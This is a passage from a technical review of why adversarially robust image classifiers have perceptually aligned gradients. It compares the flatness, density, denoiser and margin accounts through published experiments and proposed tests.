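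In another test on MNIST32, Bordt and colleagues ranked pixels by importance, removed the top-ranked ones and retrained a classifier to see how much accuracy it lost. A ranking based only on how far each pixel lies in the tangent space beat every gradient-based method, although it contains no information about the classifier. They expect this ranking to fail on images with irrelevant objects, as in BlockMNIST. On plain digits, though, an attribution map can score well on both tangency and pixel importance merely by reflecting the data.

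### The 2023 experiment with both instruments

Srinivas and colleagues used the same networks to measure both sensitivity to the manifold's directions and similarity to a score. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with each robust objective at many strengths, from almost none to far too much, and repeated the training with 10 random seeds. To measure sensitivity, they perturbed each image by the same distance in random tangent and normal directions, using the 128-dimensional tangent spaces, and recorded how far the vector of class outputs moved.

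They estimated the score with a pre-trained diffusion model, using Tweedie's formula to convert its denoiser $D$ into the estimate $(D(x,\sigma) - x)/\sigma^2$ with $\sigma = 0.5$. To compare this estimate with a classifier's gradient, they treated both as images and applied LPIPS, a learned measure of image similarity. LPIPS compares the activations that two images produce in AlexNet, an early image classifier. On photographs, LPIPS matches human judgments of similarity much better than pixel-by-pixel distance does.

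With little or no regularisation, the networks were more sensitive to off-manifold perturbations than to on-manifold ones. As regularisation increased, off-manifold sensitivity fell steadily while on-manifold sensitivity stayed roughly constant. Past a certain strength, on-manifold sensitivity also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply. Similarity to the score rose gradually, peaked at an intermediate strength and then declined. The pattern was the same for adversarial training, noise training and the gradient-norm penalty.

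Srinivas and colleagues divide this progression into three regimes. Weakly robust networks are accurate but still sensitive off the manifold. "Bayes-aligned" networks, the ones whose gradients look meaningful, are accurate and less sensitive off the manifold than on it. Excessively robust networks have lost sensitivity along the manifold as well, so they can no longer tell the classes apart reliably. It follows that training shouldn't make a classifier more robust than the Bayes-optimal one, and that robustness benchmarks should distinguish sensitivity on the manifold from sensitivity off it.

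The two-weight linear model from the flatness account reproduces the changes in sensitivity. With a penalty of $\lambda = 0.001$, its tangent weight $a$ is about 1 after 200 training steps, but its normal weight $b$ has only fallen from 0.5 to 0.48. With $\lambda = 0.1$, as before, $a$ and $b$ end near 0.91 and 0.01. With $\lambda = 10$ and enough small steps, $b$ goes to 0 and $a$ settles at 0.09, so the model barely responds to any change in its input.

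However, the gradient in the last case is still tangent to the manifold, so flatness off the manifold doesn't explain why similarity to the score declines in the excessive regime. A heavily penalised network may keep only the coarsest differences between classes, much as a linear classifier's gradient turns towards the difference between class averages under strong attacks. The network's gradient would then be blurry, still tangent to the manifold but unlike a detailed score.

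On ImageNet, Srinivas and colleagues measured only the similarity to a score. They first tested existing ResNet-18s with different degrees of adversarial training on full-size photographs, and found that similarity rose with robustness. The diffusion model worked on 64 × 64 images, so they shrank each photograph before estimating its score. They also trained their own networks on 64 × 64 ImageNet images, using $\sigma = 1.2$ for the score. These included excessively robust networks, for which both accuracy and similarity declined, as on CIFAR-10.

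### What the sensitivity curves say about the gradient

For small perturbations of equal length, the off-manifold curve crosses below the on-manifold curve where $\rho$ is at its chance level, 0.958, so the crossing does not show that the gradient has become tangent to the manifold. The table gives $\rho$ for other ratios between the two curves, measured as typical (root-mean-square) changes in one output.

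| Off-manifold sensitivity relative to on-manifold | Off-manifold fraction $\rho$ |
|---|---|
| Equal | 0.96 |
| One half | 0.85 |
| One fifth | 0.48 |
| One tenth | 0.19 |

A network can thus be half as sensitive off the manifold as on it while 85% of its gradient's squared length is normal to the manifold. Reporting $\rho$ for each network would remove the ambiguity and requires only the tangent spaces that the experiment already used.

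The start of the curves is puzzling for the same reason. If ordinary networks are more sensitive off the manifold, their $\rho$ should be above 0.958, so their gradients would lie less in the tangent space than random vectors do. Bordt and colleagues found the opposite on CIFAR-10, where the ordinary gradients in their user study had an average tangent fraction of 0.27, compared with a chance level of 0.22.

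Several differences could account for this. Bordt and colleagues trained their network on reconstructed images, which contain little of the fine detail that is off-manifold under their autoencoder. They also measured gradients directly, while Srinivas and colleagues used perturbations of finite size, so their measurements also depend on curvature. Going by their notation, Srinivas and colleagues measured changes in probabilities but compared the score with gradients of logits. The earlier two-class example showed that probabilities and logits can have different values of $\rho$.

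A more basic worry is that a small autoencoder may misidentify the manifold. With only 128 numbers to describe a photograph, it will mostly capture broad shapes and colours, so the texture of fur or grass counts as off-manifold even though real photographs vary in texture. Perturbations perpendicular to this estimated manifold would be mostly fine-grained, and a network that ignored all fine detail would appear robust to them.

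To rule this out, one could replace the tangent space with 128 smooth wave patterns that are the same for every image, or with the tangent space of a different photograph. If robust gradients align more closely with an image's own tangent space than with both substitutes, the result reflects the manifold; otherwise, it reflects blur. Repeating the measurement with longer codes would also show how much the result depends on the choice of 128.

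### Whether similarity to a score means anything

A score estimated at a clean image may contain mostly edges. A denoiser is trained on noisy images, so when given a clean photograph at $\sigma = 0.5$, it removes some of the real detail. The estimated score is proportional to that removed detail, with the sign reversed.

If one component of an image is Gaussian with variance $v$ and deviates from its average by $e$, the score of the blurred data in that direction is $-e/(v+\sigma^2)$. Suppose $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, a broad pattern of light and dark has a variance of 25 and deviates by 5, and a fine pattern has a variance of 0.01 and deviates by 0.1. The broad pattern is 50 times as strong in the image, but the sizes in the score are 5/25.25 = 0.20 for the broad pattern and 0.1/0.26 = 0.38 for the fine one, so the fine pattern is about twice as strong there. Real denoisers tell edges from noise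 better than this Gaussian model does, but the calculation shows how a score can resemble the output of a simple edge filter.

Robust gradients also follow edges, perhaps for reasons unrelated to density. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, found that training a network to concentrate its gradients on image edges is enough to make it more robust. An edge map contains no information about how common an image is. The gradient's similarity to the score should therefore be compared with its similarity to a plain edge map of the same photograph. Only a greater similarity to the score would be evidence that the network has learned something about the density.

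Srinivas and colleagues chose the noise levels $\sigma$ that gave the best-looking scores, which raises a related concern. They chose them before running the comparison, so they didn't tune it to the result, but a score selected for its visual structure is more likely to resemble any gradient with visual structure. Repeating the comparison over a range of noise levels would show whether the peak in similarity persists. It would also help to evaluate the denoiser on noisy copies of each image and average the results. Noise at $\sigma = 0.5$ typically moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 28 units, so a clean image is unlike anything the denoiser trained on at that level.

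An ideal classifier's gradient is the difference between a class-conditional and an unconditional score, but Srinivas and colleagues compared gradients with a single score. They justified using it in place of the ideal gradient by arguing that both lie on the same manifold. If lying on the same manifold is enough, a random tangent vector should also resemble the score, and measuring its similarity would show how much of the effect comes from tangency alone.

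Srinivas and colleagues could have used a better stand-in for the ideal gradient, because they had both a conditional and an unconditional diffusion model for CIFAR-10. Subtracting the unconditional score from the conditional one estimates that gradient directly. Bordt and colleagues had suggested a target of this kind in 2022, to cancel the pull towards the manifold that dominates the raw score. The difference is harder to estimate because it is small wherever the class is obvious, so it may need stronger noise. It should also be compared with the gradient of a log-probability rather than a logit.

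The main CIFAR-10 experiment by Srinivas and colleagues has little to do with classes. It compares the unconditional score with the sum of all ten logit gradients. This unweighted sum differs from the network's own marginal score, which would weight each logit gradient by its class probability. The derivatives of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits are $p_j$ for each wrong class and $p_y - 1$ for the correct one, which sum to zero. A plain gradient step therefore leaves the sum of the final layer's weight vectors at its random initial value, and weight decay only shrinks it.

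In the networks trained with noise or adversarial examples, the summed gradient is the gradient of a random combination of the features in the last hidden layer. Training never fitted this combination to anything, so any resemblance to a score must come from the features the network has learned. Srinivas and colleagues got qualitatively the same curves when they compared the predicted class's logit gradient with a conditional score. That makes the finding more robust, but it also suggests that LPIPS picks up image structure common to all classes. Comparing each gradient with the score for a wrong class would show whether the measure depends on the class at all.

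### Other ways to judge the resemblance

LPIPS also has a weakness as a measure of gradient maps, because it was fitted to photographs and distorted copies of them. Nobody has shown that AlexNet's activations match what people see in gradient maps. Repeating the user study with gradients from ordinary, robust and excessively robust models would directly test whether LPIPS ranks them as people do.

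Replacing AlexNet with a robust network is another option. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* argues that distances based on an ordinary classifier's features inherit its vulnerability to adversarial changes, and builds a distance from a robust network's layers instead. Measurements in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) support the claim about vulnerability. Under $\ell_\infty$ attack, a similarity measure based on CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, had an average accuracy of 0.0%, while measures based on two robust versions of CLIP had 20.3% and 29.2%. But using a robust measure to judge gradients would be somewhat circular, since it might favour robust networks' gradients simply because it responds to the same features. Agreement between several measures would be more convincing than a result from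 any one of them.

Classifier gradients can also be evaluated by using them to guide a diffusion model, which requires no image-similarity measures on gradient maps. *GradCheck* (2024) computed the cosine between a classifier's gradients at successive steps of image generation. For a classifier trained only on clean images, gradients at neighbouring steps were nearly perpendicular for most of the process, as random vectors would be. A noise-trained classifier's gradients were much more consistent. Guidance with the noise-trained classifier produced the intended class over 80 percentage points more often and improved the FID by 100.

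*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) compared the internal features of robust classifiers with those of a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 images, and found that the more robust classifiers tended to have features more like the diffusion model's. The paper acknowledges that better accuracy on clean images could also explain the trend. Another possible reason is that many of the most robust classifiers were trained on large numbers of synthetic images, in some cases made by the same diffusion model. A fair test would compare classifiers of different robustness that were all trained on the same real photographs.

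## Predictions on which the accounts differ

Researchers devised the accounts of aligned gradients to explain similar pictures, so their predictions often agree. The predictions differ on how a robust network should behave in less familiar situations, and the table lists seven of these. Most of the predictions follow from the formulas rather than coming from the original papers. The log-density and energy accounts share a column because both treat a logit as a log-density and differ mainly on how training brings that density close to the data's.

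| Test | Flatness off the manifold | Log-density and energy | Comparison of denoisers | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background that varies independently of the label | May appear in the gradient | Appears in logit gradients | Mostly cancels | Appears if gradients copy the image |
| Image moved off the manifold | Gradient doesn't point back | Gradient of the log-sum-exp points back | Gradient doesn't point back if classes share a manifold | No prediction |
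| Length of the gradient | Free | Fixed by the data | Fixed by the data and the noise | Fixed only relative to the gap between logits |
| Function added to every logit | Can tilt logit gradients off the manifold | Changes the density, so it matters | No effect on log-probabilities | No effect on logit differences |
| Robust training along the manifold only | Gradient stays noisy | No clear prediction | Gradient stays noisy | Gradient stays noisy |
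| Different pixel origin in training | No effect | No effect | No effect | Gradient follows the new origin |
| Very strong regularisation | Gradient stays tangent | Depends on whether training flattens the density | Gradient gets coarser but stays right for the noise | Gradient turns towards the difference between class means |

### Where the accounts agree

When the noise is weak, a classifier is robust off the manifold exactly when its gradient is tangent to the manifold, and the difference between two denoised images becomes the difference between the nearest image in each of two classes. If the classes also share a manifold, that difference is tangent to it. Then a classifier that is flat off the manifold, one that compares denoisers, and one whose logits are true log-densities could all have the same loss gradient.

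Bayes' rule determines the loss gradient of any classifier whose probabilities are correct at and around every image, so experiments on that gradient cannot show whether the classifier's logits are log-densities. A test that distinguishes the accounts must use logit gradients, strong noise, classes on separate manifolds or a classifier with inaccurate probabilities.

Robust networks probably assign inaccurate probabilities. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* reports that they are 60% to 70% confident on the CIFAR-10 test images they classify correctly, while ordinary networks are often at least 95% confident. A calibrated network's average confidence equals its accuracy. Robust CIFAR-10 networks typically classify over 80% of clean images correctly, so they seem to be underconfident.

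### A background that varies independently of the label

A class score includes every change that would make an image more typical of its class, including changes that bring an unusual background closer to the average. Background that carries no information about the class cancels out of an ideal classifier's gradient, except for suppressors, which carry no class information on their own but help the classifier correct for noise in features that do.

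The robust networks in the BlockMNIST experiments ignored the distractor, which fits both the ideal classifier's gradient and the class score. The distractor was the same pattern in every image, so in a clean image it doesn't deviate from its average, and its entries in the class score are also zero. The result counts only against the idea that gradients copy the image.

Ganz and colleagues used photographs to compare the difference between a conditional and an unconditional diffusion score with the gradients of an adversarially trained network, and judged by eye that both concentrate on the object. This is some evidence for the score-difference account, but they didn't measure how much of either gradient fell on the background.

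A proposed test is to paste cut-out objects onto randomly chosen photographs, so that the background varies independently of the class, and to measure what share of each gradient's squared length falls on the background. If logits are log-densities, the share should be large for logit gradients and small for loss gradients. If robust training suppresses everything irrelevant to the class, the share should be small for both.

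### Images moved off the manifold

The score of the blurred data distribution points back to the manifold, and its normal component grows in proportion to the distance from the manifold. For noise with $\sigma = 0.5$, this component has length 4 at a distance of 1 and length 8 at a distance of 2. A classifier that is flat off the manifold has no normal gradient at either distance. The test should use the gradient of the log-sum-exp of the logits, because the component pointing towards a shared manifold cancels in differences between class logits.

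The evidence so far is indirect. In Srinivas and Fleuret's density-ratio test, an ordinary network gave noisy images a higher density than clean ones, so its implicit density was no higher on the manifold than off it. Mirza and colleagues found that highly robust networks give attacked and clean photographs similar marginal energies. An $\ell_\infty$ attack of 8/255 can move a CIFAR-10 image by a Euclidean distance of up to 1.7. If the whole move were normal to the manifold, a true log-density blurred with $\sigma = 0.5$ would fall by about $1.7^2/(2 \times 0.25) = 5.8$. The near-zero energy gap looks more like a flat density. But attacks on robust networks may move images partly along the manifold, in which case we would expect a smaller fall.

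Vaeth and colleagues showed that a noise-trained classifier's gradients are stable on noisy images. Their measure approximates a second derivative and doesn't measure the gradient's direction, so a stable gradient could point back toward the manifold or along it.

The shrinking dimension of the set of inputs that robust networks assign to a concept is also hard to interpret. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* counts only inputs classified with more than 90% confidence, well above a robust network's usual confidence on real photographs, so the set may leave out most real images of the class. Its lower dimension could be partly due to underconfidence rather than a steeper fall in confidence away from the manifold.

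One possible test is to move photographs by increasing distances along estimated normal directions and plot, against distance, the part of the log-sum-exp gradient that points back toward the manifold. A line rising from zero would support the density accounts, and a curve that stays near zero would support flatness. Including a network with an explicit density term would check whether the method can detect a true score.

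### The length of the gradient

Tangency doesn't constrain a gradient's length, because halving the gradient doesn't change its off-manifold fraction. But a score's length depends on how quickly the density changes.

In the earlier example, two equally common classes scatter with variance 1 around the averages (2, 1) and (0, 1), so the true difference between their log-densities is $2x_1 - 2$. A classifier that uses a quarter of this value as its logit difference makes the same decisions, and its gradient has the same direction but a length of 0.5 instead of 2. At the image (2, 1), it gives the correct class a probability of 0.62 instead of 0.88. The length of its loss gradient there is only slightly off, at 0.19 instead of 0.24, because the lower confidence makes up for most of the shallower slope. A test of gradient length should therefore use the gradient of the difference between two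 logits.

Published measurements mostly concern the loss gradient. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues summed the absolute values of its entries for each of 10,000 ImageNet images. For Swin-B, a vision transformer, the average was 3,892 in an ordinary network and 37 in an adversarially trained one. Every account predicts this decrease, but not its size. Loss gradients can also be misleading. In the same comparison, an ordinary ResNet-50 resisted a ten-step attack on only 0.25% of images. Its average on those images was 0.03, about 100,000 times smaller than on the rest, probably because the network was so confident that its loss was almost flat.

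Their main experiment, which is more informative, trained a Swin-B on unaltered images with a penalty on the sum of the loss gradient's absolute entries. The network classified 51.6% of images correctly under $\ell_\infty$ attacks of 4/255, compared with 56.1% for an adversarially trained network, and the two networks' gradient maps looked alike. Penalising the gradient's size was therefore enough to change its direction. This is a difficulty for versions of the energy account that rely on attacked images, since the penalised network never trained on any. The penalty failed on a ResNet-50 with ReLU activations but worked when smooth activations replaced them, which fits the earlier point that a small gradient at an image guarantees little unless something also rules out rapid changes nearby.

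Zhu and colleagues' score-matching figures do depend on gradient length, but a completely flat energy would have scored better than all four of their networks. A more direct test, also a proposal, would rescale a noise-trained classifier's logits so that it is calibrated on noisy images. The test would then compare the gradients of the classifier's logit differences with differences between conditional diffusion scores at the same noise level. The denoiser account predicts equal lengths as well as similar directions.

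### A function added to every logit

Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit changes the implicit density but leaves the predictions and loss gradients unchanged. Unlike the other accounts, the log-density accounts therefore depend on training finding the right $g$.

*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* suggests that adversarial training protects gradients from arbitrary manipulation, because the attacks used in training depend on those gradients. This is plausible for small, rapid variations in the loss, but it doesn't hold for $g$, because attacks on the cross-entropy follow the loss gradient, from which $g$ cancels. One can therefore shift the logits of a robust network as freely as those of an ordinary one.

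Wang and colleagues generated images with one robust CIFAR-10 network, and the FID barely changed when they switched from raising the marginal energy at each step to lowering it. This suggests that most of what made the images recognisable came from the part that distinguishes the classes rather than the part they share.

A cleaner experiment, so far only proposed, would make several copies of one robust network that differ only in $g$. One copy could use log-probabilities as its logits, which removes the shared part, and another could add the log-density of a separately trained energy model. People would then compare the logit-gradient maps. Since the copies make identical predictions, any difference people see would have to come from the density, not the classifier's decisions. Anti-score-matching couldn't isolate the density's effect because it also changed the logits' curvature and the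 network's accuracy.

### Training the gradients directly

So far, robustness has been the cause and aligned gradients the effect. Ganz and colleagues reversed the experiment by adding a term for the direction of the gradients to the ordinary loss:

$$\ell(f(x),y) + \lambda \sum_k \Big(1 - \cos\big(\nabla f_k(x),\, t_k(x)\big)\Big) .$$

Here $t_k(x)$ is a target direction for class $k$, so each CIFAR-10 image trains ten logit gradients, one per class. Training uses no adversarial or noisy images, and the cosine does not depend on the gradient's length, so nothing penalises large gradients.

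The main target is the difference between the conditional and unconditional scores, which is the gradient of an ideal classifier. Both scores are estimated with a single diffusion model, trained with an extra label meaning "no class". The noise level is intermediate because the two scores are almost identical when there is little noise, and their difference has little to do with the particular image when there is a lot.

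The simpler targets have the form $r_k - x$, the vector from the image $x$ to a representative $r_k$ of class $k$. The representative was either an arbitrary training image, the class mean, or the nearest image from a limited set. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Under $\ell_2$ attack of 0.5 (%) | Under $\ell_\infty$ attack of 8/255 (%) |
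|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Target: one arbitrary image | 79.46 | 46.63 | 13.50 |
| Target: class mean | 81.41 | 47.25 | 11.24 |
| Target: nearest image | 80.65 | 42.12 | 7.51 |
| Target: score difference | 78.56 | 55.39 | 23.97 |
| Adversarial ($\ell_2$) | 86.79 | 60.82 | 19.63 |
| Adversarial ($\ell_\infty$) | 82.49 | 56.57 | 37.59 |

Training with the score difference sometimes did better than adversarial training. Under Euclidean attacks of size 1, twice the size used to train the adversarial $\ell_2$ network, it gave 30.4% accuracy, compared with 18.8% for that network. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, it gave 66.0% accuracy under attacks of size 0.5, compared with 46.0% for adversarial training. A larger $\lambda$ made the gradients look more aligned and the network more robust. Adding the score-difference term to adversarial training raised the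 $\ell_2$ robustness of a TRADES network from 57.4% to 62.7%.

These results show that changing the gradients' direction can cause robustness, but not that the gradients have to be perceptually meaningful or resemble a score. Using a single arbitrary photograph per class as the target gave 47% robustness, even though such a photograph is a poor guide to what would make an image look like that class.

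The form of the simple targets suggests why. The arrow $r_k - x$ is the gradient of $-\tfrac12\|x-r_k\|^2$. If every logit had this form, the difference between two logits would have the gradient $r_k - r_j$ at every image, and the network would pick the class with the nearest representative. Such a classifier would have no ripples, and no gradient in directions unrelated to the representatives. The real networks are far more accurate than a comparison with ten photographs could be, so they must differ greatly from this classifier, but the extra term pulls them towards a simple, smooth function.

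Removing irrelevant directions can also make a network more robust without a penalty on length. In the tilted-boundary example, the margin is proportional to $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, so reducing the off-manifold fraction $\rho$ from 0.9 to 0.5 more than doubles the margin. The flatness and margin accounts therefore both predict the main result.

Two further targets would help separate the explanations, though both are only proposals. One is a fixed image of static for each class. If static gave as much robustness as a photograph, consistency would matter more than perceptual content. The other is the conditional score without the unconditional score subtracted. A logit's gradient should equal the conditional score if the logit is a log-density, but most of that score would point back to the manifold and contain little information about the class.

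*Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues, 2021) also provides evidence that a good model of the data does not guarantee robustness. Its classifiers, built from score-based generative models, were more accurate on CIFAR-10 than any earlier generative classifier, but adversarial perturbations still fooled them. Evidently, a model can fit the density of photographs well on average while the differences between its class densities remain sensitive to small perturbations.

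### Robustness along the manifold only

If gradients align because of flatness in normal directions, making a network robust only along the manifold shouldn't help. In the model with two weights, a penalty of $0.1a^2$ on the tangent weight alone reduces $a$ from 1 to 0.91 and leaves $b$ at 0.5, so the off-manifold fraction rises slightly, from 0.20 to 0.23. The margin account also predicts little improvement, because the boundary stays close to the images in normal directions. The denoiser account predicts the same, because the training data never leave the manifold. A large improvement would support Tsipras and colleagues' suggestion that robust networks have aligned gradients because they rely on features more like those people use.

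Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) introduced this kind of training in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*. Their attack changes an image's code and decodes the result, so the attacked image stays on the manifold. One dataset consists of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated at random, so the manifold is known. On this dataset, ordinary adversarial examples left the manifold almost at right angles, and their nearest points on it were almost always the original images. On-manifold attacks changed features such as a letter's slant. Training on them substantially improved accuracy on new images, especially with few training examples, but gave no protection against ordinary attacks.

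In *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Lin, Lau and colleagues repeated the experiment with more complex images. They projected about 77,000 ImageNet photographs from ten broad classes onto the manifold of a generative network and trained ResNet-50s on the projected images.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Under pixel attack (%) | Under on-manifold attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.72 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
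| Adversarial, in pixels | 73.31 | 38.88 | 7.23 |
| Adversarial, on the manifold | 78.10 | 0.25 | 27.53 |
| Both | 77.96 | 37.86 | 20.53 |

On-manifold and off-manifold robustness are largely separate. Pixel-based training left the network vulnerable to perturbations along the manifold, as we would expect if this training mainly reduces sensitivity in directions normal to it.

However, the accuracy column conflicts with a prediction by Srinivas and colleagues that more robustness along the manifold must come with worse performance on new images. Here it came with better performance, probably because many tangent directions, such as a letter's slant, are irrelevant to its class. A network loses accuracy only when it becomes less sensitive to the directions that separate classes. The flatness account should therefore distinguish between these two kinds of tangent direction, as its version with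 a signal manifold does.

Both experiments measured accuracy, so they did not test the prediction about gradients. A proposed follow-up would compute $\rho$ for all four kinds of network in the table and show people the networks' gradient maps. It would not need a separate autoencoder, because the manifold is known exactly. If the network trained only on the manifold had recognisable gradients, that would be a serious problem for the flatness, margin and denoiser accounts.

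### A different zero for pixel values

If the pixel origin is moved after a network is trained, and the biases are adjusted to compensate, the network's gradient stays the same but its alignment with the image changes. Moving the origin before training is a stronger test, because the margin account then predicts a different gradient.

In *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) make the prediction explicit in a newer form of that account. They call a classifier normal-aligned if all its logit gradients at each training image are multiples of that image. They consider data so sparse that the network can adjust its loss on each image separately. Near an image, they write the logits as $Jx + b$, where the rows of $J$ are the logit gradients. They prove that if $\|J\|^2 + \|b\|^2$ is limited, the lowest loss requires normal alignment.

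This follows from looking for the smallest $J$ and $b$ that give a desired vector of logits $v$ at $x$. The solution is

$$J = \frac{v\,x^\top}{1+\|x\|^2}, \qquad b = \frac{v}{1+\|x\|^2} ,$$

and every row of $J$ is a multiple of $x$. Walker and colleagues also prove that such a classifier has the largest possible margin, according to its local linear approximation, if the bias term is limited. This is the same term that loosened Etmann and colleagues' bound.

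The theorem's result depends on which pixel value is set to zero. For the image (2, 1), the gradients are multiples of (2, 1) if black is zero, but of (1, 0) if the grey (1, 1) is zero. Scores and tangent directions don't change when all the data shift together. One could test this difference directly by repeating the same robust training with pixel values from 0 to 1 and from −1 to 0. The training would have to penalise biases, as in the theorem, because otherwise the first layer's biases could absorb the shift.

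Exact normal alignment can't describe robust image classifiers. If every class's gradient were a multiple of the input photograph, following it could only raise or lower the photograph's contrast at first, and the steps towards "dog" and "frog" would differ only in size or sign. Following a robust network's gradients instead adds parts of the chosen class. Partial alignment is still possible. Walker and colleagues found more of it in larger robustly trained CIFAR-10 networks, and on a subset of MNIST it decreased as they added more altered copies of the training images, as their theory of sparse data predicts.

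Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, measure resemblance by how well an edge map of the image matches an edge map of its loss gradient. This measure doesn't depend on whether black or grey is zero, because adding the same brightness to every pixel leaves the image's edges unchanged. Across 38 image classifiers and vision-language models, the model with the better match was also the more robust under attack in about 84% of comparable pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Shuffling the positions of the gradient's entries made the ranking much worse. Resemblance between gradient and image thus tracks robustness even when it is measured without the inner product used in the margin argument, but no general theory yet connects the two.

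### Very strong regularisation

In Srinivas and colleagues' experiments, the input gradient's similarity to the score peaked at moderate robustness and then declined. The flatness account implies that during this decline the gradient stays tangent to the data manifold while the network stops distinguishing classes, whereas the margin account implies that the gradient becomes a blurred difference between class averages.

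Under the denoiser account, the gradient may still be correct. Stronger training noise hides more detail, so the ideal gradient becomes coarser. Srinivas and colleagues compared every CIFAR-10 network with a score at the same noise level, 0.5, which may have been the wrong target for the most strongly regularised networks.

A network that loses sensitivity hasn't necessarily departed from the ideal either. In the example with only the images 1 and −1, the ideal gradient at the clean image 1 falls from 0.24 for $\sigma = 1$ to 0.19 for $\sigma = 2$ and 0.06 for $\sigma = 4$, so even a perfect noise-trained classifier becomes less sensitive once the noise is strong enough. The advice not to make a classifier more robust than the Bayes-optimal one therefore has a definite meaning only for a given noise level.

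One set of networks trained at increasing noise levels would be enough to compare these predictions. The measurements for each network would be the off-manifold fraction, the cosine with the difference between class means, and the similarity to the difference between denoisers at the network's own noise level. If similarity to the denoiser difference stays high while similarity to a fixed score declines, the denoiser account is right about strong noise.

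### From classifier to generative model

Chang Ortega and colleagues also found a peak between two extremes, but they varied the weight on modelling the data instead of the strength of a robustness penalty. Their joint energy-based models maximise

$$(1-\alpha)\,\log p_\theta(y \mid x) + \alpha\, c\, \log p_\theta(x)$$

on average over the data. The factor $c$ rescales the density term so that both terms have equally large gradients with respect to the weights. Without it, one term could be orders of magnitude stronger and $\alpha$ would mean little.

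The best weight differed across the comparisons with people. It was about 0.3 for the image regions people found useful for recognising an object, 0.5 for judgments of gloss, 0.6 for the similarity of distorted image patches and 0.8 for people's uncertainty about ambiguous CIFAR-10 images. Chang Ortega and colleagues suggest that choosing useful regions depends mostly on what separates the classes, while uncertainty depends more on how typical an image is. They describe this interpretation as post hoc.

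Some measures peaked at an intermediate $\alpha$, but the tendency to classify by shape instead of texture kept rising with $\alpha$ and reached about 0.7, compared with 0.96 for people. The best overall score on that benchmark still came at an intermediate $\alpha$, apparently because the score also includes accuracy.

Srinivas and colleagues also found a peak in the middle, but such a peak is weak evidence for any one mechanism. Both curves fall where the network stops distinguishing classes well, in one case because a penalty overwhelms the classification loss and in the other because the weight on that loss approaches zero. The vertical axes also differ, since Srinivas and colleagues measured similarity to a score and Chang Ortega and colleagues measured agreement with people.

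That difference suggests measuring similarity to the score, robustness and agreement with people in the same series of networks, trained on pixels with increasing $\alpha$. Raising $\alpha$ directly trains the marginal density, so the gradient of the log-sum-exp should increasingly resemble the unconditional score, perhaps all the way to $\alpha = 1$. Agreement with people about useful regions peaked at $\alpha = 0.3$, and beyond that the attribution maps became less focused on the object. If similarity to the score keeps rising while agreement falls, people aren't responding to the score as such. If agreement instead follows robustness, the density term may help mainly by making the network smoother.

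Robustness alone poorly predicts agreement with people. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared models on 106 benchmarks of similarity to human or animal vision and to human performance. Average similarity in behaviour explained at most 7% of the variation in accuracy under attack, and similarity to brain recordings explained at most 13%. The attacks were very weak, changing each pixel by at most 1/255.

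Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used a harder test. They generated 1,008 images, on each of which two of four robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices about half the time. Exactly one classifier in a pair agrees with each choice, so the average had to be 50%, and this result shows only that none of the four was clearly more human-like than the others. The more informative result is that 17 other robust classifiers agreed with people on 67% of choices, while people agreed with one another on 81%.

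Reznik and colleagues also mention earlier experiments with smaller images in which people tended to agree with a robust network over an ordinary one. Robust training may therefore bring a network's decisions closer to people's without making them the same. The generated images are also far from the photographs at which researchers usually plot gradients, so a network could have recognisable gradients near real images while its class boundaries still differ from people's elsewhere.
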